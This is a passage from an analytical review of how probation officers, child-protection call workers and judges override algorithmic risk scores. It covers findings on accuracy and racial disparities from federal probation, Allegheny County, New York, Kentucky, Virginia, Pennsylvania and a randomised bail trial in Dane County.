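The officers seem to have had a little insight. At each level, the people they picked out had odds of rearrest about 10% to 25% higher than the others, whereas Chevalier found that one step up in a summary rating went with almost double the odds among people with the same total. But the officers greatly overestimated the difference. Raising someone from low to low/moderate amounts to a forecast that the chance of rearrest is about 17%, and the true figure was 7.4%. When Cohen and colleagues included the policy overrides, even the small increase in odds almost disappeared. An earlier study by Cohen and other colleagues (2016), covering 58,524 federal assessments, also found that overridden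 people reoffended about as often as others at their original level.

Cohen and colleagues report a more striking result, that the odds of rearrest were about 60% lower for overridden people than for similar people whose original level was the same as the overridden people's new level. A man whom an officer moved from low to high is therefore compared with men who scored 13 or more, so he will almost always look safer. The result confirms that officers raised levels too far, but it does not show that they picked people at random.

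Closer supervision may have prevented some offences, which would mean the officers' insight was better than the table suggests. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the final levels. This argument fails because both rates cover the same 27,480 people, sorted in two ways, and would match however well supervision worked. Supervision would have to prevent many offences to hide a large amount of insight. That is possible, but override records alone cannot show whether it happened.

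### Lowering a level

Federal officers lowered only about 250 risk levels, almost all at their own discretion. They lowered the levels of 33 of the roughly 22,000 people whom the PCRA rated high risk.

Officers moved only 175 people down to low risk, and police rearrested 17 of them (9.7%). About 137 of the 175 had scored low/moderate, and the rest had scored higher. Similar people who stayed at those levels had rearrest rates of 16% to 28%, so the people the officers moved down were rearrested only about half as often as their scores predicted. Seventeen rearrests is a small number, but the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. It also fits the earlier calculation that an officer needs less skill to correct a high rating than a low one. In Quebec, where staff lowered 144 adults' levels and raised 93, Guay and Parent found that the two kinds of override had different results,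 although accuracy fell for the overridden group as a whole.

The federal officers thus made their best changes when they lowered a person's risk level, which they hardly ever did. Incentives may explain why. If someone reoffends after an officer has lowered their level, the officer's written justification is in the file, whereas nobody notices when an officer supervises a harmless person too closely. Cohen and colleagues write that many officers regard people convicted of sexual offences as untreatable and think the system should "err on the side of caution".

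The reasons that officers wrote down point to another cause. Cohen and colleagues coded the justifications for 11,502 discretionary overrides, some of which gave several:

- drug or alcohol problems, 25%
- mental health problems, 14%
- failure to comply with conditions, 12%
- violent history or tendency, 12%
- history of sexual offending, 10%
- criminal history, 10%
- being new to supervision, 10%
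- electronic or other location monitoring, 9%

More than half of the justifications involved something that the PCRA already measures, such as drug use, criminal record, work or friends. Officers may believe that the formula gives these factors too little weight, but they counted the same facts twice, as Green and Chen's crowd workers seem to have done in the laboratory. Staff in Quebec were also more likely to raise the risk level of young people with high scores for criminal history, friends, personality and attitudes, all of which the YLS/CMI had already counted.

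Location monitoring differs from the other reasons for an override because it concerns the officer's workload. Supervising someone with an ankle tag takes more time, and raising the risk level was a way to record this. These overrides were not forecasts, so comparing them with rearrests is a poor test of officers' judgement. A separate workload field on the form would keep workload out of the risk level.

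Despite their results, Cohen and colleagues do not recommend banning overrides. Officers who cannot change a risk level may ignore it, or may adjust the item ratings until the formula gives the level they want, as some Catalan prison staff in Portela's focus groups described doing.

### Which groups officers moved

Cohen and colleagues report the ethnic make-up of the people with each type of override, and of the whole caseload. Dividing one by the other gives the share of each group that officers moved:

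| Group | Any override | Sexual-offence policy | Officer's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 16.3% | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Black | 7.6% | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Hispanic | 6.2% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Other | 12.1% | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| Men | 11.4% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Women | 6.7% | 0.5% | 5.4% |

Nearly all the overrides raised a level, and federal officers raised white people's levels about twice as often as Black people's. The policy on sexual offences accounts for most of the difference, because white people made up 68% of those it covered. It also explains why officers raised men's levels more often than women's. When officers used their own discretion, they overrode men's and women's levels at almost the same rate, and the gap between white and Black people was much smaller.

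Part of the remaining gap could arise because an officer cannot raise someone who is already in the top category. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp found in 2016 that Black people score higher than white people on the PCRA on average, so a larger share of them may already be in that category. A fair test would compare Black and white people with the same original risk level, but the published tables do not allow this comparison.

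These overrides probably narrowed the gap in risk levels between Black and white people, but they made the levels less accurate. Officers closed some of the gap by placing thousands of white people in higher risk categories than their later conduct warranted, which did not lower any Black person's level.

The Canadian evidence on ethnicity is less detailed. Orton and colleagues found that the use of overrides in Ontario varied by gender, race and type of offence. In 2015, Wormith and two colleagues compared 1,692 Indigenous people with 24,758 others and found that overrides made predictions of general and violent reoffending less accurate in both groups. Their total sample is close in size to that of the 2012 study, so the two studies may well share most of their data and should not count as independent confirmations.

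Canada's federal prison service scores each new prisoner on a scale that suggests minimum, medium or maximum security, and staff may override the result. In 2022 the Auditor General reported that the service placed Indigenous and Black prisoners in maximum security at about twice the rate of others, and blamed both the scale and staff's frequent overrides of it. Staff discretion did not make up for the scale's unequal results. Security levels also reflect the risk of escape and of trouble inside the prison, so rearrest figures could not show whether the placements were right. People in maximum security usually have less access to the programmes and gradual release that help prisoners get out.

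Many US counties use a short points scale to decide whether to hold an arrested child until the court hearing, and staff can override it too. Chappell, Maggard and Higgins studied these overrides in *Exceptions to the Rule?* (2013). Parent et al. (2022), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, cite their work as evidence that overrides lower an instrument's predictive value, in line with the findings for probation.

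### Child protection in Allegheny County

The strongest evidence that discretion can narrow racial gaps comes from a setting outside criminal justice, the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. They decide the case itself, and the question is whether to look into a family, not whether to punish anyone. They also have a caller's account of events, which a probation officer filling in a risk form may not have.

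Since August 2016 the workers have had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, describes its two models. One estimates the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home, and the other the chance that somebody will report the child again. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20, each point covering a twentieth of cases. The worker sees only the highest score that either model gives to any child in the family. If a child scores 18 or more on the removal model, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

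Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have produced alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation was 20% for the tool alone and 9% for the workers, according to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). Fogliato and colleagues also found that the gaps were much smaller with staff than with the tool alone.

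*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this narrowing as workers reducing bias by overriding the tool's mistakes. But workers could have produced it without recognising any mistakes. As the section on fairness measures shows, reviewers who change ratings at the same rate in both groups shrink any gap between them. Suppose that, whatever the child's race, workers investigated 25% of the reports the tool would have dropped and dropped 30% of those it would have investigated. A gap of 20 points would then become one of 9. If the tool would have investigated half of all reports, workers would be disagreeing with it a little more than a quarter of the time, which is plausible because they also had information from the telephone call. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers did not override the tool at different rates for different groups.

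They also found that the racial and economic gaps were about the same after the county introduced the tool as before. This suggests that the workers' decisions were already less unequal than the tool's would have been, and that the tool changed them too little to remove that difference. The workers were not ignoring the scores, since their decisions did become more closely aligned with them. The county never adopted a policy of following the tool alone. It had introduced the score to help workers with reports where the caller's information was incomplete or unclear.

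### Better judgement or weaker use of the score

For some time after the launch, a software fault fed the models wrong information, mostly zeros in place of counts from the family's records, so some workers saw the wrong score. Fogliato and colleagues later recalculated the scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. When it was too low, workers usually still sent the family for investigation. However, they showed a slight tendency to defer to the tool when closing a report needed a supervisor's approval.

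This is stronger evidence of good judgement than any in the probation studies. But the fault gave the workers an unusual advantage, because they could see the records that the tool had read as zeros. A worker who could see several earlier reports about a family had good reason to distrust a score of 4. This is close to Meehl's broken-leg case. The workers' success here does not show that they can improve on the score when its inputs are correct, as they usually are.

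Other research suggests that workers relied on the score less than its designers intended. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Anna Kawakami and colleagues found that Allegheny's call workers had been told very little about how the tool worked and thought it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly. The workers turned learning about the tool into a group game.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct source, verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. If call workers in Allegheny do the same, the score has much influence only at the ends of the scale, and decisions on most reports depend on the caller's account and the worker's habits, much as they did before 2016.

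Disregarding middling scores would be sensible, since they carry little information. But a worker who disregards a score of 11 has not found an error in it, which counts against treating the smaller gap in Allegheny as a correction. The gap probably narrowed mainly because the final decisions combined the score with less unequal human judgement, and partly because workers noticed faulty scores.

The workers' smaller gap would be fairer if Black and white children faced the same danger at home, because equal rates of investigation would then be right. Whether they did is hard to check from the outcomes the tool predicts. One is removal from home, which the child protection system decides, and the other is a new report, which depends on who gets reported. Rates of both could be higher for Black families for reasons other than danger to the child, much as arrest records can reflect policing.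 For families whom nobody investigated, there is often no evidence of whether the child was harmed, which is the selective-labels problem again.

Two field experiments in child protection have tested the effect of giving staff a score, which avoids having to guess what the tool would have done alone. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months, with access to the score assigned at random. Supervisors who saw the score sent more of the highest-risk children to foster care or services and treated the others much as before. New reports of maltreatment fell, and the study found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

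*Better Together?* (2025) reports that differences in child harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income were half as large when staff had an algorithm's help. The estimates were not statistically significant, and the result for Black children is especially uncertain because they were only 4% of the sample. Staff without the algorithm investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers adjusted for underlying risk factors. Unaided discretion was more unequal in this study, contrary to what the Allegheny comparison might suggest.

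## Observational studies of judges who see risk scores

Court studies examine the last point at which people influence the outcome, when a judge decides the case. A judge who departs from a risk score may send someone to jail, while a probation officer who raises a risk level may make the person report more often. The tools in the main studies are formulas, so the evidence concerns judges using their discretion alongside scores and applies to SAVRY only by analogy. Researchers can rarely control what judges see, so they work from court records. Some simulate what an algorithm would have decided in past cases, and others compare a court's decisions before and after it adopted a tool.

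### Missing outcomes and other aims

A simulation has to deal with the selective-labels problem, which is that nobody knows how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The simplest method assumes that he would have behaved like released people with the same record. This assumption fails if the judge jailed him for a good reason that the record omits, such as a threat he made to a witness.

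Judges have aims besides predicting risk. If a simulation counts a decision that reflects a judge's view about punishment as a bad forecast, it makes the algorithm look better than it is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the "omitted payoff" problem. It is worst in sentencing, where judges also consider punishment and deterrence, and mildest in bail, where the law in some places allows them to consider only what the defendant might do before trial.

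A before-and-after comparison avoids much of this. Suppose a county arrests 1,000 people in a year and jails 200 of them until trial, and 120 of the other 800 miss a court date or commit a new offence. The next year, with a new tool, it jails 150 and has 125 such failures. A researcher can compare 120 with 125 without guessing what anyone in jail would have done, because both totals are observed. The comparison is also valid whatever the judges' aims were. But police tactics, caseloads or the law may have changed in the same year, so a careful study needs a comparison group that the tool did not affect. Estimating what would have happened had judges always followed the tool would still require guessing what some jailed people would have done if released.

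### Simulated bail decisions in New York

The best-known simulation concerns bail in New York City. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, chose bail because the judge's task is narrow. The judge decides whether to detain a defendant by predicting whether the defendant would fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision trees and compared its choices with the judges'.

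They got round much of the selective-labels problem by using differences between judges. Cases reach New York judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. Suppose that, from the same mix of defendants, lenient judges release 900 of every 1,000 and stricter judges release 800. A researcher can start with the lenient judges' 900, whose later conduct is on record, and treat the 100 with the highest algorithmic risk scores as if they had been jailed. That leaves 800 people with known outcomes to compare with the stricter judges' 800. If 135 of the 900 failed to appear and the algorithm's 100 included 40 of them, its released group has 95 failures. If the stricter judges' group has 112, the algorithm would have prevented more failures to appear while jailing the same number of people.

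This method can only simulate jailing more people. To simulate releasing people whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume how those people would have behaved, and they ran the simulation under several assumptions.

With the same number of people in jail, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or with no more crime, it could have cut jailing by up to 41.9%. It could also have reduced racial disparities at the same time. The gains remained when the researchers allowed for judges who prefer to release people with jobs or spouses. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, rather than offences such as robbery. Both figures also assume that the algorithm decides every case, whereas courts use scores as advice.

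The simulation also shows where the judges went wrong. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. When stricter judges jailed more people, they drew from the whole range of risk instead of taking the next riskiest. Judges seem to have given too much weight to the current charge, since they often released high-risk people charged with something minor and were hard on low-risk people charged with something serious. A second model, trained to imitate the judges, did better than they did. It applied their habits, including the bad ones, consistently, so the difference in performance is a rough measure of what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call noise.

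These judges may have been pursuing aims that the simulation ignored. A judge might, for example, care more about a missed court date in an assault case than in a shoplifting case. Ashesh Rambachan addressed this objection in a 2024 article that used the same data but assumed much less about what judges want. He looked for choices that no reasonable set of aims would justify. Suppose that released defendants with a history of missed court dates fail to appear 40% of the time, while jailed defendants with no such history would have failed to appear at most 25% of the time. The researcher can work out that ceiling from the records of more lenient judges. Whether a judge wants to jail fewer people or to prevent missed court dates, the judge should free the second group before the first.

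Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes of this sort, a figure that Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* also reports. His method cannot show that the other judges forecast well. He found that letting an algorithm take over only the decisions with systematic mistakes improved on the judges alone. Letting it take over all decisions gave ambiguous results, which depended on how society weighs the harm of jailing people against that of missed court dates. These findings are more cautious than the 2018 result and probably a better guide to policy.

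### Judges against their own tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The judges in the New York simulations never saw the algorithm they were compared with. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

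The city's tool adds up points for facts such as age, criminal record and pending charges, and gives each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for failing to appear and another for new criminal activity. It recommends detention when the score for new criminal activity is 6, which was the case for about 16% of cases. Judges released 54% of the people the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing, overriding the tool in 18% of cases overall. Court staff who prepared the reports could also propose an override. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always for a harsher outcome, much as US probation officers do.

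A judge may override a tool because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers did, or because she disagrees with it about who is dangerous. Only the second kind of override tests her skill as a forecaster. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they tested whether fewer of those she released missed court or were arrested again than if she had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

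Some of those low scorers were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate the algorithm's result. Within a given shift, cases reach judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar set of people below any given score. Suppose that among these low scorers, judges who release 80% find that 13.0% of those they release misbehave, and judges who release 90% find that 13.3% do. Extending a straight line through those points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 13.6% for the algorithm. If the first judge's own figure is 16%, her discretion has added 2.4 percentage points.

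Angelova and colleagues found that judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, to about 15.9% of the people they released. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The result changed little when they counted only new arrests, only missed court dates, or the social cost of each type of misconduct. When they replaced most of the extrapolation with worst-case assumptions, the share was still at least 87%.

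The estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than a random choice of the same number of defendants has a margin of error of about 28 points either way, so the true share could be less than half. It also depends on a second estimate, that 14.7% of all defendants would misbehave if the city released everyone. Since 15.9% of the 83% who were released did misbehave, the second estimate implies that only about 9% of those kept in jail would have misbehaved had they been released. Judges were far more likely to jail people with the highest scores, so such a low rate would be surprising. The second estimate has a margin of error of two points, and at the top of that range the rate for the jailed group would be about 20%, which is more plausible. Most judges may still have been no better than chance, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that they did worse than the tool.

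Angelova and colleagues also calculate that the city could release everybody, about 1,950 more people a year, and have a lower misconduct rate among released defendants than it has now. The total amount of misconduct would still rise. Of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, and about 13 of those misbehaved. If the city released all 100, nearly 15 would.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, probably not by luck. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges' results in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. Angelova and colleagues also compared how often judges released white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave, which is close to a test of error-rate balance. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm would have had, and accurate judges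 were more likely to be in this group.

### What the better judges did differently

The researchers then divided the judges into "high-skill" and "low-skill" groups. The high-skill group included every judge with more than a one-in-ten chance of having beaten the algorithm, so it is larger than the 10% who did. The published averages imply that this group handled about a fifth of the cases. High-skill judges reduced misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while low-skill judges increased it by 3.5.

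The two groups overrode the tool equally often, and for people who were similar on the tool's own inputs. They differed in how they used facts that the tool ignores. Judges in the low-skill group were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, and people for whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to a victim, even though those facts did predict misconduct.

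Angelova and colleagues also found that low-skill judges released fewer defendants after handling the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, although the crime had no bearing on the next defendants' risk. The high-skill judges' rates did not change. Among all the judges, the fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. This is unusually direct evidence of how discretion can widen a racial gap, because the judges were reacting to a crime that somebody else had committed.

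In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill group said they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail, and less on demographic factors, mainly race. These answers may partly reflect which judges know what they ought to say. Judges who had worked in the police were less likely to be in the high-skill group, and no other personal characteristic predicted skill. The researchers tested about eight characteristics, so one result of that size could easily arise by chance.

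None of this fully explains the better judges' advantage. The researchers built a model to imitate these judges, using everything in the tool plus the extra facts they had coded from the reports, but it did no better than the algorithm. The 1.5-point advantage must have come from something else, possibly information the researchers did not code or combinations of facts their model missed. The judges had little chance to learn anything in court, because they usually decided from the written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

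Another possible explanation is that the better judges changed what defendants did. They ordered supervision more often than the low-skill group (by 12.8 points), as well as drug or alcohol conditions (9.3 points) and stay-away orders (7.2 points), and they set money bail less often. If a treatment order keeps a defendant out of trouble, the judge will look like a good forecaster without having predicted anything. The method cannot distinguish between these explanations because it treats each defendant's conduct on release as fixed. The difference matters to courts because, if the conditions explain the results, a court could copy them without having to find judges who predict well.

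### Kentucky's lenient default

Judges who face public criticism after a released defendant commits a crime may welcome a recommendation they can point to. A 2011 change in Kentucky can be used to test this, because it made a risk score a mandatory part of the bail decision and set a lenient default for defendants below the highest level of risk.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined the results using records of more than a million cases. Judges changed the way they set bail, but the share of people released rose only slightly, and the change wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Neither missed court dates nor pretrial arrests fell. The gains predicted by the New York simulation did not appear, mainly because the simulation had not modelled how judges would use the scores.

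Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common in marginal cases. An earlier draft, Albright (2024), put the increase at 50% and suggested that the recommendation gives judges "reputational cover", since a judge who followed the tool can share the blame if a defendant is arrested for a violent offence. If that is right, a tool can change decisions without improving anyone's forecast, and the threshold for a lenient recommendation, which officials choose, may matter as much as the accuracy of the score.

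According to Lee and colleagues, Albright found in a study of the Kentucky reform that judges overrode the default to impose harsher bond conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

Stevenson, by contrast, found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different trends across the state. The two results may be compatible, because harsher bond conditions do not always keep someone in jail, and much of a statewide gap can come from differences between counties in how far judges adopted the reform. Together, the results suggest that the racial effect was clearer in judges' orders than in the jail figures.

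### Virginia's judges and young defendants

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly so that judges could divert low-risk people from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied its effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). High scores led judges to give longer sentences, and low scores shorter ones, but the public safety gains the designers expected did not appear.

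Judges departed from the tool's advice in predictable ways. They were more lenient than it recommended towards young defendants, and leniency was also associated with employment and marital status. Black defendants received longer sentences than others with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think that bias against people outside the judge's own group may explain this racial disparity.

Judges' leniency towards young defendants is better explained by their views on blame than by bad forecasting. Age is among the strongest predictors of reoffending, so an accurate tool will give young people high scores. But many judges see youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. A score that measures only risk favours a harsher sentence for the younger defendant. By overriding the tool, Virginia's judges narrowed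 the difference in sentences it would have created between age groups, but they also widened the difference between Black and white defendants. Whether discretion reduces unequal treatment therefore depends on which groups are compared, even within a single court system.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the diversion recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Young defendants, however, would have received longer sentences, as Pruss (2023) notes in *Ghosting the Machine*.

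To estimate the extra reoffending, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that imprisoned people would have behaved like released people with the same score. The New York researchers worked to avoid this assumption, which probably makes full compliance look safer than it would be. Suppose that 20% of released people with a certain score reoffend, and that judges have imprisoned 100 others with the same score. Under the assumption, 20 of those 100 would reoffend if diverted. If the judges had noticed something worrying about them and the true rate is 30%, compliance would produce ten more reoffenders than estimated.

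The tool's influence also declined over time, as it had in Kentucky, contrary to legal scholars' frequent worry that judges will come to rely on scores without thinking.

### A tool that judges ignored in Pennsylvania

In July 2020, after a decade of preparation, Pennsylvania's criminal courts began using the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which gives each person 0 to 18 points based on facts such as age, sex and earlier convictions. People under 21 get 5 points for age, and people over 49 get none.

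The judge never sees the points. The state's sentencing commission removed one contested feature after another in response to more than 100 public submissions, most of them hostile and many about race. In the final version, a small box reads "Additional Information" if the person is at low or high risk, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is a suggestion that the judge order a pre-sentence report, which might lead to an alternative to prison.

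Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, as well as probation officers and commission staff. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. They called it "useless", "a waste of time" and "a non-thing", and some of these critics strongly supported risk assessment in general. The commission's early analysis also found no effect on sentencing. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, and they were probably more familiar with such tools than most judges. The typical judge may therefore have given the tool even less attention.

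Pruss attributes this behaviour to the way the courts work rather than to distrust of algorithms, the explanation psychologists often give. Some counties order a pre-sentence report for nearly everyone and others for hardly anyone, so a prompt to order one made little difference in either. Judges had also received poor information about the tool, and after the changes that made it less objectionable, it provided little information. An outside audit in 2019 had projected that the tool would make counties more consistent in ordering reports, but the calculation assumed that judges would follow its suggestions.

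Scores can have just as little effect on experienced professionals outside the courts. For each of 19,545 applications to a selective US university, Lee and colleagues randomly chose which of two equally accurate models supplied the score that admissions officers saw. The models often disagreed, but a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

### Reviews of the effects on jailing and race

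Pooled results from all kinds of tools look more favourable. A systematic review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies of agencies that introduced risk assessment. The odds ratio for incarceration was 0.63, which implies that if 30% of people were incarcerated before a tool was introduced, about 21% would be afterwards. For reoffending it was 0.85, which would turn 30% into about 27%. Taken at face value, the reduction in incarceration is not small, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the review's estimated reductions as small.

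Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Agencies often adopt a tool as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people, so a simple before-and-after comparison measures the effect of the whole effort, not of the tool alone. The Kentucky study, which covered more than a million cases and found a small, short-lived change, is a more believable guide to how scores affect decisions when judges are free to ignore them.

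Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that introducing a tool changed racial disparities in either direction. They also noted a shortage of good studies. An average near zero could also hide effects that cancel out. For example, the pooled figure would barely move if a reform freed more white defendants in one county and more Black defendants in another, or if a few judges in a court narrowed the gap and others widened it. Few of the studies report results for individual judges, although much of the variation in the mid-Atlantic data is between judges.

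## Randomised trials in courts

Researchers who use court records have to infer what judges would have done without a risk score. In a randomised trial, chance determines which cases come with a score, so on average cases with and without one differ only in what the judge saw. Only one randomised trial of a risk score in a criminal court appears to have reported results. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin, at the point where a judge makes a decision in the case.

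### How Dane County tested the score

At the first hearing after an arrest, a Dane County judge chooses between a signature bond, where the defendant signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing, and cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money with the court to go free. Cash bail does not always lead to detention, because some people pay it, and some people with signature bonds stay in jail anyway, for example because the immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

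*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes how a court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Nobody else knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only for even-numbered cases. The printout showed the scores, a recommendation and the facts behind them. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record, so the judge had some information that the PSA did not use.

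The PSA gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violence. A second formula combines these with other information, such as the type of charge, to recommend a signature bond or one of three levels of cash bail. The researchers simplified the recommendation to either a signature bond or cash bail.

The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published results cover only each person's first case in the first 12 months, with a year of follow-up. That leaves 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled.

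### How far the judge followed the recommendation

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations in both groups.

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
| Cash bail, where the PSA recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
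| Cash bail, where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA recommendation 70% of the time when the judge did not see the printout, so seeing it does not explain most of the agreement in the cases where the judge did. Seeing the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, more than chance would usually produce. The judge became a little harsher where the PSA recommended cash bail and a little more lenient where it did not. These changes cancelled out, and both groups had 705 signature bonds.

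### Counting errors that nobody can see

The judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone whom police then arrest for a new crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The second error never shows up in the records because of the selective-labels problem.

The new-arrest counts published by Imai and colleagues show how random assignment avoids this problem. The counts come from an early version of the data, in which 28% of defendants had a new arrest, compared with 25% in the 2025 article.

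| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail, conduct on a signature bond unknown | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The first kind of error is in the top row, and it was 1.1 points less common when the judge saw the score.

For the second kind, let *S* be the share of all defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe *S*, but chance assigned the cases, so it should be the same in both groups. Some of these people got signature bonds and appear in the second row. The rest got cash bail unnecessarily. Their share is *S* − 52.4% without the score and *S* − 53.1% with it. Subtracting one from the other removes *S*, so unnecessary cash bail was 0.7 points less common with the score. (The running text of the 2025 article gives this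 step with the wrong sign, but its theorem is correct.)

Adding the two differences gives 1.7 fewer errors per 100 defendants when the judge saw the score. The margin of error on these raw counts is about 7 per 100 either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics and also found no significant difference, either in all errors combined or in each kind separately.

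The method cannot be used to calculate the judge's total number of errors, because that depends on *S*. It also assumes that seeing the score affects a defendant's conduct only through the choice of bond. This assumption would fail if a judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behaviour, or if the score led the judge to order closer monitoring, which the analysis leaves out.

### The recommendation without a judge

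The PSA did not decide any case on its own, but the researchers know what it recommended in every case. When it was harsher than the judge, the outcome is on record because the judge gave the defendant a signature bond, but when it was more lenient, the outcome is missing. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem at a small-loans company he advised, which had no repayment records for applicants its staff had turned down.

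The researchers can therefore only put limits on the difference in errors between the PSA and the judge. Among cases where the judge did not see the score, the PSA recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision in 195 and more lenient in 89. Suppose police rearrested 60 of the 195. The PSA would have been right about those 60 and wrong about the other 135, a net 75 more errors than the judge. If all 89 would have been rearrested on a signature bond, the PSA makes another 89 errors more than the judge, and if none would have been, it makes 89 fewer. Its total is therefore between 14 fewer errors than the judge's and 164 more. The group whose judge saw the score had only 70 cases where the PSA was more lenient and the outcome is unknown, and Ben-Michael and colleagues combined the two groups to narrow the range.

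Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that following the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone would have produced substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, while the difference in missed rearrests was generally not statistically significant. For new arrests, the judge alone was clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed rearrest. In the 2024 preprint of the article, this threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent arrests. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any weighting they tried.

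Chouldechova's sources weigh the errors the other way, counting a missed reoffender as at least 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, the trial does not settle the comparison for new arrests. The threshold for violence is low because only about 5% of defendants had a new violent arrest. Almost every cash bail therefore counts as an error, which almost automatically favours the more lenient decision-maker.

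Leniency also explains part of the gap for new arrests. The PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge working without it imposed cash bail on 25%. If both had chosen defendants for cash bail at random, and 28% of defendants would be rearrested on a signature bond, the PSA would have made about 5 more errors per 100 defendants, even with no difference in skill. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. The Dane County result is mainly evidence that the county's cut-off for recommending cash bail, which it could change, was too harsh by this measure. The result is only weak evidence that the judge ranked defendants better than the PSA.

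Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a general-purpose language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. They had not trained it on defendants' later behaviour or told it what share of people to release, so the test is weak evidence of how a model built for the task would perform.

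### Race and sex

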